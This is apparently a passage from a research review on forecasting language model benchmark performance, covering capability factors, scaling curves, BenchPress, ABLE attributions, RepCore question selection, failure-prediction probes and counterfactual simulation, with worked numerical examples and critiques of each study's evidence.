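The test also provides little evidence about ability, because it uses no benchmark scores. The models only read the texts, so a model could produce well-matched directions for mathematics without being able to solve any problems. Much of the matching may come from vocabulary. In a harder test with all 94 categories, matching by activations was correct 12.0% of the time, and matching by counts of words and word pairs was correct 10.1% of the time. The rate for randomly grouped benchmarks was 1.0%.

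Some of the labels are doubtful too. The sample text for "uncertainty metacognition", meaning a model's awareness of what it doesn't know, is a GSM8K math problem about buying a pen and some paper. When Li and colleagues clustered the directions without using their 13 broad families of categories, the clusters hardly matched those families (an adjusted Rand index of 0.05 to 0.13, where 0 is chance). Mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks often separated from the rest, but reasoning tasks were mixed with tests of facts, social understanding and safety.

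The researchers tested whether directions built from benchmark texts can affect a model's behaviour. Using these directions, they changed whether a model refused a request in 82% to 91% of cases, and also changed how much probability a model gave to false answers. These experiments show that such directions can have causal effects, but they don't test whether two mathematics benchmarks depend on the same parts of a model.

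### Which correlations should the internals match?

A capability factor comes from correlations between benchmarks, so a direct comparison should start with those correlations, but not in raw form, because nearly all raw correlations are high. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks correlate positively, with an average correlation of 0.82.

The same paper removes the general factor and correlates what remains of the scores. GSM8K then correlates at 0.53 with HumanEval and at −0.80 with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. MATH, a set of competition problems, correlates at 0.59 with GPQA. These results could reflect a division between carrying out a procedure and harder reasoning, but subtracting a component always makes some of the remaining correlations negative. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations would have to average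 −0.25. The paper's core set of five benchmarks also covers only 19 models.

Removing the general factor could also remove a real shared ability. It would be better to remove the part of each score that training compute predicts. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between two benchmarks, and rᵢ and rⱼ are their correlations with the logarithm of compute, the correlation that remains is

(rᵢⱼ − rᵢrⱼ) / √((1 − rᵢ²)(1 − rⱼ²))

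Question format can also distort the correlations. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 benchmarks across 32 models. Scores on MMLU's history questions agreed more closely with scores on its chemistry questions than with those on another history benchmark. Two benchmarks with the same format might also share neurons for handling it, so format alone could make the two descriptions match.

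Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by finding words in ordinary text and using how well a model predicts them to forecast its score on a benchmark. They called two benchmarks similar if models had similar difficulty predicting their sets of words. On this measure, the effects of format largely disappeared. The average correlation was 0.285 between benchmarks with the same function and 0.105 between those with different functions. Mathematics and logic correlated at 0.21, while programming was the most isolated function. This method still measures what models predict, and the researchers leave internal activations to future work.

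### How to compare the two tables

A direct comparison would have four steps:

1. Test many models on the same benchmarks and correlate every pair of benchmarks, with scale removed.
2. Inside several of the models, measure how many important neurons each pair of benchmarks shares, or how much disabling one benchmark's neurons harms the other.
3. Correlate the two tables, using one pair of benchmarks as one data point.
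4. Shuffle the benchmark names in one table and repeat step 3, to see how often chance produces as good a match.

Suppose we do this with four benchmarks, using invented numbers. Word problems and general knowledge each correlate at 0.9 with the logarithm of compute, and programming and reading each correlate at 0.6.

| Pair of benchmarks | Raw correlation | With scale removed | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
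| Word problems and programming | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Reading and general knowledge | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Word problems and reading | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Programming and reading | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Programming and general knowledge | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Word problems and general knowledge | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.02 |

Word problems and general knowledge have the highest raw correlation, 0.79, but scale alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. With scale removed, their correlation is (0.79 − 0.81)/0.19, or −0.11. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the raw correlations and the neuron overlaps is only 0.26. It rises to 0.90 when scale is removed.

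To test whether a match of 0.90 could easily arise by chance, we shuffle the four benchmark names in the overlap table. Swapping "word problems" and "reading", for example, lowers the match to −0.67. Of the 24 possible assignments, the real one gives the best match, although two others reach 0.89. It would rank first by luck 1 time in 24, or about 4%. We have to shuffle whole benchmarks rather than the six overlaps separately because each benchmark appears in three pairs.

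With four benchmarks, there are only 24 ways to assign the names, so the probability of getting the best match by chance can't be lower than 1 in 24. With ten, there are more than 3.6 million ways. Using more models also reduces the effect of chance on correlations like those in the third column, from typically about 0.25 with 20 models to about 0.11 with 80. Models from the same family help less than unrelated ones.

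### Choosing the inside table

Neuron overlap seems stable enough for such a test. Han and colleagues compared the overlap tables for their 46 tasks across six models and found an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70. This means that if we picked two pairs of tasks at random, the pair that shared more neurons in one model would also share more in another roughly 85% of the time. The tables of ablation damage agreed somewhat less (τ = 0.59).

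Whole components would be a worse choice than neurons. The component circuits that Li and Subramani found overlap heavily whatever the task, so the overlaps vary little and leave little to compare with benchmark correlations. Their neuron circuits show the kind of contrast the test needs, because most overlap little while those for the two halves of ARC reach 0.35 to 0.56.

Scores on some benchmarks fall more than others after any damage to the model, so researchers should first subtract the loss caused by disabling random neurons. Disabling the neurons for word problems may also harm programming more than disabling the neurons for programming harms word problems. A correlation has only one value for each pair of skills, so researchers have to average the two effects before comparing them with it.

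A good match would show that benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together across models also tend to rely on the same parts of a model. It would not show whether models score higher on a factor because those parts work better. A poor match could have several causes, including separate mechanisms that improve together during training.

### Has anyone made the comparison?

Two targeted searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no study that compares the two tables. The searches could have missed a study that appeared elsewhere or described the comparison in different terms.

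Existing results allow a rough check of only one pair of benchmarks, GSM8K and HumanEval. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they correlate at 0.53 after the general factor is removed. Both also appear in Kim and colleagues' table of Ability Impact Scores. If the two benchmarks relied on the same parts of a model, they should be sensitive to the same removals, but their two sets of ten scores correlate at only 0.03. With so few data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.65, so the two results don't clearly conflict.

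Han and colleagues' tasks would be a good starting point, because 46 tasks give 1,035 pairs and the neuron overlap data is already available. Researchers would still need to test several dozen models with known training compute on the same tasks. The six models in the neuron study answered between 81% and 85% of questions correctly on average in each domain, so the new sample would also need weaker models, or the scores might vary too little to correlate. Even a clear match on these short-answer tasks might not extend to GSM8K, where models usually write out their working.

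## How well do benchmark factors forecast new performance?

Benchmark factors forecast a model's score fairly well when other models have already taken the same test. They do worse on tests that resemble no others, and on their own they can't forecast a score on a test that no model has taken.

### Three kinds of forecast

A forecaster may want to predict how a new model will do on a task that many other models have been tested on, such as GSM8K, or how a model with scores on many benchmarks will do on a new task. The hardest case is a new model on a new task, where neither has any scores.

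Ruan and colleagues and Kearns both tested such forecasts. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) also tested them, using a method called BenchPress and scores from much newer models.

| Study | Scores to forecast | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 30 stronger models, then 20 later ones, on tasks that weaker models had taken | New model, known task |
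| Ruan and colleagues | GPT-4 and Claude 2 on agent tasks | New model, known task |
| Kearns | The top-scoring fifth of models on each of 19 tasks | Known model, partly new task |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 27 newly released models on existing benchmarks | New model, known task |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 23 benchmarks, using only 5 to 20 models' scores on each | Known model, nearly new task |

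None of these studies tested a new model on a wholly new task.

Every forecast for a "new" model used some of that model's other scores, so the models weren't completely new either. Ruan and colleagues' equations could in principle forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet, by estimating its capabilities from its planned training compute and the trend in its family, but their tests used each model's actual scores on standard benchmarks.

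### From weaker models to stronger ones

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves on 47 base models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then tested the curves on 30 stronger models. One of these, Llama-3 70B, was trained with 75 times as much compute as Llama-2 7B. They also computed the principal components from the weaker models alone, so the stronger models' scores couldn't influence the components.

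Four of the tasks came from a list of "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. On all four, forecasts from the components had much lower errors than forecasts from training compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by fitting only models below a quarter of the usual compute limit, because many models above that level already had near-perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to compute the components.

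Forecasting a sudden rise in performance from weak models is difficult because small errors in their scores cause large errors in the forecast. Suppose three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 score 2%, 5% and 12% on a task. A sigmoid fitted to the logits of these scores forecasts 70% for a model with a capability of 6. If the third model had scored 9%, the forecast would be 53%. On a test with 250 questions, a difference of 3 points could easily be luck. Fitting the curve to 47 models reduces this problem, but the forecast still depends heavily on the few models whose scores have begun to rise.

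Ruan and colleagues used three components partly because three gave the lowest errors in most of their experiments, so their original results look slightly better than they should. To guard against this kind of bias, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. The forecasts for GSM8K, when models answered without writing out their working, were "a bit off" but still better than forecasts from compute.

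This is the best evidence that the method works, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that hadn't come out. However, the check covered only four months and ended on 1 September 2024, before the full release of OpenAI's o1, so it did not test the reasoning models that followed.

### Forecasting the benefit of a technique

The same method can forecast how much a prompting technique will help stronger models. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without written working and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its steps. The gap between the curves is the expected benefit of chain-of-thought. They added a third curve for self-consistency, which samples five worked solutions and takes the most common answer. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted stronger models' scores in all three conditions. The benefit of chain-of-thought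 grew faster with capability than the additional benefit of self-consistency.

Testing a small set of well-chosen models can be enough to make these forecasts. Ruan and colleagues looked for small sets of model families whose capabilities varied enough to estimate the curve accurately. Twelve models chosen this way gave much the same forecasts as all 47, while random sets of models gave noticeably worse ones.

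### The agent forecasts

The claim that simple benchmarks can predict how well a model will act as an agent rests on much less data. Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to take actions over many rounds. They held out the top 10% of models on each as a test set, which contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench and only GPT-4 for AgentBoard.

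The forecasts were close to the real scores, even though each of these models scored over 10 points higher than any model used for fitting. But one or two models are too few to estimate the typical error. GPT-4 was also well ahead on the ordinary benchmarks, with 86% on MMLU compared with 70% for GPT-3.5, so any sensible method would have forecast a high score. Its result therefore tested only whether the curve could predict the size of the lead.

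The fitted curves gave the most weight to HumanEval, a programming test. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that programming ability is important for agents. But with so few models and such highly correlated benchmarks, the data can't separate the effect of programming ability from that of other abilities that improve with it.

### Factors, components or size?

Kearns compared three ways of forecasting scores on the 19 reasoning tasks in his table of 4,395 models. He left out one task at a time and computed each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the omitted task to estimate how scores on it depended on those capabilities, and forecast the scores of the top 20%. The forecasts therefore still relied on about 3,500 models' scores on the omitted task.

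One method used factors from his model that includes the effect of size, another used principal components, as Ruan and colleagues did, and the third used only parameter count. He measured each method's mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and actual scores) after transforming the scores to undo their S-shaped curve.

| Task left out | Factors with size | Principal components | Size alone |
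|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 0.082 | 0.094 | 1.112 |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | 0.146 | 0.096 | 1.682 |
| Web of lies | 4.835 | 5.500 | 7.084 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.879 | 10.087 | 25.289 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 1.156 | 1.473 | 3.561 |

Both capability methods had lower errors than forecasts based on model size on all 19 tasks. Benchmark scores evidently contain useful information beyond parameter count, even though the main factors track scale. Some of that information could still be about scale, since parameter count is only a partial measure of it.

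The advantage of factors over principal components is much less certain. Factors did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but about 70% of the difference in average error comes from one task, temporal sequences. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 for factors and 0.99 for principal components. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). His test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Comparing the published errors task by task is more sensitive, but still gives a p-value of about 0.18. This experiment doesn't show that separating out measurement error improves forecasts, though the theoretical case for doing so may be sound.

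Choosing test models by their scores on the missing task favours those that did unexpectedly well on it, so the forecasts will tend to be too low. But all 19 tasks come from one benchmark and have the same multiple-choice format, so a task from elsewhere would probably be harder to forecast.

### Filling gaps in a table of newer models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos wanted to know whether developers could skip some benchmarks and predict the scores instead. They collected public scores up to May 2026 for 84 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the table had scores. BenchPress fills each gap in four steps:

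1. Convert percentage scores to logits.
2. Standardise each benchmark's known scores.
3. Add together the model's average on its known benchmarks and a correction from two factors.
4. Convert the result back to a percentage.

The correction is u · v, where u holds two numbers for the model and v holds two for the benchmark. An algorithm fits these numbers to the known scores while keeping the numbers small. Suppose a benchmark has a mean logit of 0.4 (60%) and a standard deviation of 0.9. A new model is 0.8 standard deviations above average on its other benchmarks, and the two factors add 0.3. The forecast logit is 0.4 + (0.8 + 0.3) × 0.9 = 1.39, or 80%. Without the correction, the forecast would be 75%.

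To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid about half of each model's known scores and predicted them. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 when predicting each benchmark's average. An updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, gave a median error of 4.4 points.

This test is easier than forecasting a new release, because the table includes models released after the one being predicted. In a stricter test, the researchers forecast the performance of each of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, using only models released before it and a few of its own scores, chosen at random.

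| Known scores for the new model | Reported median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

These figures are too favourable because the reported medians include each known score as a forecast with no error. Half of the 27 models had 34 or fewer scores in total. For a model with 34 scores, ten of them known, the median falls between the 7th and 8th smallest of the 24 real errors. For Grok 3 Beta, which had only 21 scores, the reported median of 0.5 points is the smallest real error. The known scores distort the median less for the three models with the most scores, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose median errors with ten known scores were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points. The figure for five known scores is distorted much less than the figure for ten, so an error of about 5 points is believable.

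A median also doesn't show the worst cases. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated intervals that should contain the true score 90% of the time, and these were typically 27 points wide. For a forecast of 70%, such an interval would run from about 56% to 84%. That might be precise enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, but not to distinguish models with similar scores. The predicted scores ranked two models correctly 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points. Including pairs with smaller gaps lowered this to 84%.

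### Forecasting a nearly new task

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested how many models' scores on a benchmark are needed to predict the rest. For each of 23 benchmarks in turn, they hid most of the scores and left the other benchmarks unchanged. The median error was 5.8 points with five known scores and 4.7 points with twenty. The intervals meant to contain 80% of true scores narrowed from 32 points to 23.

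So a known model's score on a nearly new task is roughly as predictable as a new model's score on a known task. But the benchmarks tested here were popular ones with scores from at least 30 models, and developers had been working to raise scores on many of them. Scores on a new test of something no developer has worked on might follow a different pattern.

### Do the forecasts need factors?

Good forecasts don't show that models really have two or three underlying abilities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted each benchmark directly from the few benchmarks that correlated most strongly with it, without computing any factors. This method's median error was about 4.7 points, almost the same as BenchPress's, but it could predict only 84% of the hidden scores. The main advantage of factors was that they could predict all of them.

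The best number of factors for forecasting may also differ from the number of abilities. Ruan and colleagues had the lowest errors with three components, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos with two. A third factor might be real but too small to estimate from a table that is three quarters empty, in which case leaving it out would improve the forecasts.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran Ruan and colleagues' method on their own table, using the eight benchmarks with the most scores. Its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for their method, BenchPress. But Ruan and colleagues' method was designed for nearly complete tables, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that it is better suited than BenchPress to forecasting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table.

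Information from outside the table can also help. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 a model's known scores and the results of five similar models, and asked it to predict a missing score. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of the models and benchmarks were hidden and 3.5 points when they were included. GPT-5.5 may have used relevant information about the models from its training data, or it may have memorized some of the published scores.

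### Saturated benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found smaller errors on benchmarks with a narrower spread of scores, so a low median error across many benchmarks may partly reflect the inclusion of benchmarks that are easy to forecast. For example, if every model scores between 94% and 97% on a benchmark, a guess of 95.5% is never off by more than 1.5 points, but it gives almost no information about which model is better.

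Ruan and colleagues note that strong models score close together near the top of HellaSwag, while weak models all score near chance on MMLU. Their first component covers a wider range of ability because it combines tests of different difficulty, but researchers would still have to replace the tests once the best models reached the top scores on all of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that their recommended set of five benchmarks applies only to their current table.

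Similarly, if every model so far has scored at chance, a curve fitted to their scores can't show when scores will start to rise. When Ruan and colleagues tried their method on newer, harder benchmarks, they left out those on which no existing open model did meaningfully better than chance. Their results therefore apply only to tasks on which some models have already made progress.

### New training methods

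Ruan and colleagues' method assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a shared set of capabilities. A new training method can break this assumption by raising scores on familiar benchmarks without raising performance on other tasks by the usual amount. That may be why some models did worse on Yu and colleagues' Skill-Mix test than their ordinary benchmark scores suggest. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for benchmark questions that appear in a model's training data. They also found that Phi models, which were trained on synthetic text, began to benefit from chain-of-thought earlier than other families but then improved more slowly.

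The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 partly tests whether the forecasts hold for a new training method, because the table contained hardly any earlier reasoning models apart from o1. With five of its scores known, the median forecast error was 7.2 points, the second highest of the 27 models. The new training method may not be the reason for this large error, because the table was at its smallest then, with 23 older models. The error for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost as large, at 7.0 points, with 56 older models in the table.

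Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided their models into thirds by release date and forecast the newest third from each of the other two. Forecasts from the middle third were significantly better than those from the oldest (p = 0.002), so a set of factors becomes less useful over time unless researchers keep adding recent models. Two factors still gave the lowest error on the logit scale when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the newest 17 models from the table and forecast each one separately. The relationships between benchmarks may therefore change without affecting the best number of factors.

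### Tasks unlike the others

In Kearns's results, accurate forecasts depend heavily on having similar tasks in the data. Scores on penguins in a table and reasoning about coloured objects correlate at 0.93, and both tasks involve recalling details from a list. When Kearns left out either one, the other was still in the data, and the errors were among the lowest. Web of lies, whose correlation with one of the other tasks is only 0.11, had some of the highest errors with all three methods. Kearns's transformed scale may also contribute to large errors. On that scale, the difference between 98% and 99% counts as much as the difference between 50% and 67%, and the test models are the ones with the highest scores.

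Benchmarks help predict performance on another benchmark when their scores correlate with its scores, and a shared subject is neither necessary nor sufficient. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the one they were predicting, the errors rose. Removing every benchmark in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, made no detectable difference, apparently because other benchmarks supplied much the same information.

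BenchPress also forecast a model's scores less accurately when the researchers removed all the models with closely matching scores. Removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect. A model with strengths and weaknesses that no earlier model shared would be hard to forecast, however many benchmarks the table contained.

### A new model on a new task

Factors can't forecast performance on a task with no scores, because a forecaster needs models' scores on that task to estimate the three weights and the difficulty in Ruan and colleagues' curve. With fewer than four models, many different curves would fit the scores equally well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos often had this problem when they applied the method to their own table, where hiding scores left some benchmarks with as few as two models.

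A forecaster could guess the weights from a similar task, but would first have to decide which task is similar, and the results on categories suggest that a task's subject is a poor guide to this. The forecaster could also use the questions themselves, for instance by rating how much knowledge or how many steps of reasoning each one demands and comparing this with what a model has managed before. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite work by Park and colleagues, who had language models predict scores from written descriptions alone. Any such method would need testing on benchmarks published after the forecast, because a language model may already have seen the results for older ones.

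## Do internal measurements forecast performance better?

Forecasters can already predict benchmark scores fairly well from other scores, and there is no good evidence yet that internal measurements do better. Internal measurements seem more useful for predicting whether a model will get a particular question right, including when the wording changes. Most internal methods require access to a model's weights, so they can't be used on closed models, whose weights are private.

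### Describing a model by the words it relies on

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ABLE*, turned attributions into a list of 256 numbers for each of 239 open models, then used the lists to predict benchmark scores. Their attributions score the words in a question, not the parts of a model, so the method doesn't locate a skill. It has four steps:

1. Give each model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of six benchmarks.
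2. For each token in a question and each answer option, multiply the token's initial vector by the gradient of the option's log-probability and add up the results. If the vector is (0.5, −1.0) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1), the token's score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.
3. Add up the token scores within each word, so that models with different tokenizers become comparable. If a model splits "Natalia" into two tokens with scores of 0.3 and 0.4, the word scores 0.7.
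4. Combine the roughly 100,000 word scores into 256 sums with random weights, which approximately preserves the distances between models.

Wang and colleagues then tested forecasts for a new model on a known task. They left out one model at a time, fitted a linear formula to the other models' scores on a benchmark, and predicted the missing score. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.82 on HellaSwag to 0.89 on ARC.

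Four of the five benchmarks also supplied some of the 1,200 questions. This overlap explains very little of the result, because removing a benchmark's own questions changed its correlation by at most 0.024.

### Could size or family explain the correlations?

Model size and family could explain much of the result. The models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. In Kearns's data, forecasts from size alone had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on the most predictable task. His models and tasks were different, but such forecasts would probably do well here too.

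Model family may matter even more. Wang and colleagues deliberately included models derived from one another, such as Llama-3-8B and several fine-tuned versions of it, so when they left out one of these models, its close relatives stayed in the data. Suppose each family has five models and differences between families account for 70% of the variation in scores. Predicting each model's score from the average of its four relatives would then give a correlation of 0.80 with the real scores.

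The attribution lists contain information about model family. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from two models' lists whether the models had a documented relationship. It was 87% accurate, compared with about 67% for always answering "unrelated". They do not report a forecast of benchmark scores from size or family alone, or a test that leaves out a whole family.

The ABLE paper compares ABLE with two methods that describe models by their outputs. ABLE's rankings of models on six benchmarks had an average Kendall's τ of 0.63 with the real rankings, which means about 82% of pairs were in the right order. The output methods ordered about 76% and 74% of pairs correctly. Outputs also reflect model size and family, so ABLE's lead suggests that its attributions either contain something extra or reflect size and family more precisely. The exact figures are uncertain, because in another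 analysis in the paper ABLE ordered 73% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, where its τ implies 80%.

### Choosing test questions with activations

Internal measurements can also help researchers choose which benchmark questions to ask. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepCore, which selects 10 to 50 questions to stand in for a benchmark with thousands.

Zhang and colleagues first ran ten "source" models on the whole benchmark and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token of each answer. They trained a small neural network to predict whether each answer was right, then used it to compress these activations to 32 numbers per answer. They averaged these numbers over the ten models, grouped similar questions together and picked the most central question in each group.

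A new model answers only the chosen questions. RepCore then fits a line that predicts the model's chance of answering any other question correctly from the share of source models that got it right. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the new model gets 13 of the 20 chosen ones right, and its fitted line is 0.2 + 0.7 × share. If the share averages 0.6 across the other 980 questions, the model's predicted chance on them averages 0.62. Its estimated score is (13 + 980 × 0.62)/1,000, or about 62%.

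The table shows the results for GSM8K with 20 questions, averaged over ten random choices of source models.

| Method | Information used to choose questions | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepCore | Activations | 0.872 | 4.7 points |
| GP-IRT | Estimated difficulty, from right and wrong answers | 0.839 | 5.7 |
| Random choice | None | 0.815 | 6.0 |
| AnchorPoints | Patterns of right and wrong answers | 0.802 | 13.4 |

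Activations probably help because ten models' answers carry little information about each question. Ten models can produce only 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers. Questions that all ten get right have the same pattern, but activations can still distinguish them.

The advantage is modest, however. With 50 questions, RepCore's error on GSM8K was 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 when the questions were chosen at random. On BIG-Bench Hard with 20 questions, GP-IRT's error was slightly lower than RepCore's (6.8 versus 6.9 points), though RepCore ranked the models better. The methods also differ in how they estimate the full score, so activations may not account for the whole difference.

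RepCore can forecast performance on a nearly new task because it needs full test results from only ten models, but the model being forecast must still answer part of the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on nearly new benchmarks with median errors of about 5 to 6 points without asking the model any of the questions, though they used different models and tests. Unlike other internal methods, RepCore works for closed models, because it needs activations only from the source models.

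The activations also reflect more than difficulty. On BIG-Bench Hard, the main dimension of the compressed activations correlated with question difficulty at about 0.46. Among questions of similar difficulty, the activations still separated types of task.

### Predicting a single answer

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model will get a particular question right, which a benchmark score doesn't show. The probes use the model's activations from before it starts to answer.

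They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the words in each question and another that saw only its length. These results are averages over three mathematics datasets:

| Model | Questions right | Probe | Words only | Length only |
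|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The Qwen models answered each question once, while GPT-OSS's answer was the most common of five. The probes usually contained information that the question's wording did not, although length was a better predictor for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

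Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that success becomes harder to predict from the activations when a model reasons for longer. This makes sense if the outcome depends on steps that the model hasn't yet taken. But the word classifier also got worse with more reasoning, so the remaining failures may be harder to predict by any method. One of the three datasets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At high effort, GPT-OSS got 93.3% of them right, which leaves two failures for a probe to detect.

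A larger test, on 2,975 competition problems, gives better evidence of the decline. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Here too, the correlation for predictions from words alone also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25. Other probes were much better at predicting how difficult the problems were for human students, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A probe may therefore detect that a problem looks hard without detecting whether this model can solve it.

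These probes forecast a known model's performance on new questions from a known task. The probes for MATH were trained on 6,000 questions labeled with the model's own results. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics would work on programming. They cite Cencerrado and colleagues, who found that a direction associated with correct answers transferred well to new factual questions but had an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K.

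In principle, averaging a probe's predictions over a new set of questions would forecast the model's score on the whole set. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because it measures only the order of the predictions. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, and a probe gives those a 90% chance of being right and the others an 80% chance. The probe's AUROC is 1, but it forecasts a score of 85% when the actual score is 50%.

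### Testing a mechanism on changed inputs

A probe can also fail when the wording of a task changes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to avoid this by using only activations that cause the model's answers. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, one of which was to judge whether an item's price falls within a given range. Their most accurate method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

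1. Propose an algorithm for the task. For prices, it checks that the item costs more than the lower limit and less than the upper one.
2. Find directions in the residual stream that carry the algorithm's intermediate results. Copying these from one prompt into another should change the answer in the way the algorithm predicts.
3. Take the same activations from a new prompt and copy them into several prompts that the model answers correctly. In the simplest case, if the model's answer to the new prompt appears in nearly all of them, predict that the answer is right.

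Suppose the model answers "yes" to a new prompt and to nine of ten altered prompts. The new answer gets a score of 0.9, which suggests that it follows from the intermediate results rather than from incidental wording.

Huang and colleagues developed each predictor on ordinary prompts and tested it on changed ones. The table gives AUROC scores on five of the ten changes for three predictors: counterfactual simulation, the probability the model gave to the first tokens of its answer, and an ordinary probe at the end of the prompt.

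| Task and change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Finding who received a gift, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

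Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. The ordinary probe was much less reliable. When the researchers reworded the prompts about gifts, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than chance. A probe's high AUROC on familiar prompts is therefore weak evidence that it will work on unfamiliar ones.

The method had less advantage on ordinary prompts. On MMLU, for instance, the model's own confidence was a slightly better predictor (0.81 to 0.79). Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the model must run again for every altered prompt. The most important limitation is that someone must already know roughly how the model does the task. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues could use only the multiple-choice format, since the subjects have little else in common. All ten tests kept the task the same, so they don't show that the method could forecast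 performance on a new task.

Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it would be right, so affecting the answer isn't enough to make an activation a good predictor either. Huang and colleagues suggest the model computes these activations correctly even when it goes on to make a mistake.

### Patterns that predict a rule without causing it

An internal pattern can also forecast behaviour that it doesn't cause. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, the acceptable strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while the others met neither condition. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The researchers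 then tested the models on strings such as "))((", where the two rules give different answers.

They examined each model's attention heads on familiar strings to try to predict which rule the model would follow on new ones. Some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which is the sign of bad nesting. Models with at least one such head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. None of the one-layer models had such a head or learned the nesting rule, but the pattern also held separately among two-layer and three-layer models, so depth alone doesn't explain it.

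Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. After this change, models with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, while models with another type followed it more. The second type had therefore interfered with the rule, even though its presence predicted that a model would follow it. In a separate experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. A similar kind of head predicted which grammatical rule they would follow, although disabling it hardly changed their behaviour.

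These results give some reason to question the usual preference for causal evidence. Ablation is still the better way to learn how a model works, but a forecaster only needs a measurement that reliably accompanies the behaviour. The effects of ablation can also depend on the inputs. Removing the bracket models' attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed it substantially on the new ones.

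This is the closest any of these studies comes to forecasting a new model's performance on a new task. Someone who found a nesting head could guess which rule a model would follow before anyone had tested a model on the new strings. But the researchers knew the two likely rules in advance, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such structures are harder to identify outside artificial tasks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge for current interpretability.

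### What each method predicts and needs

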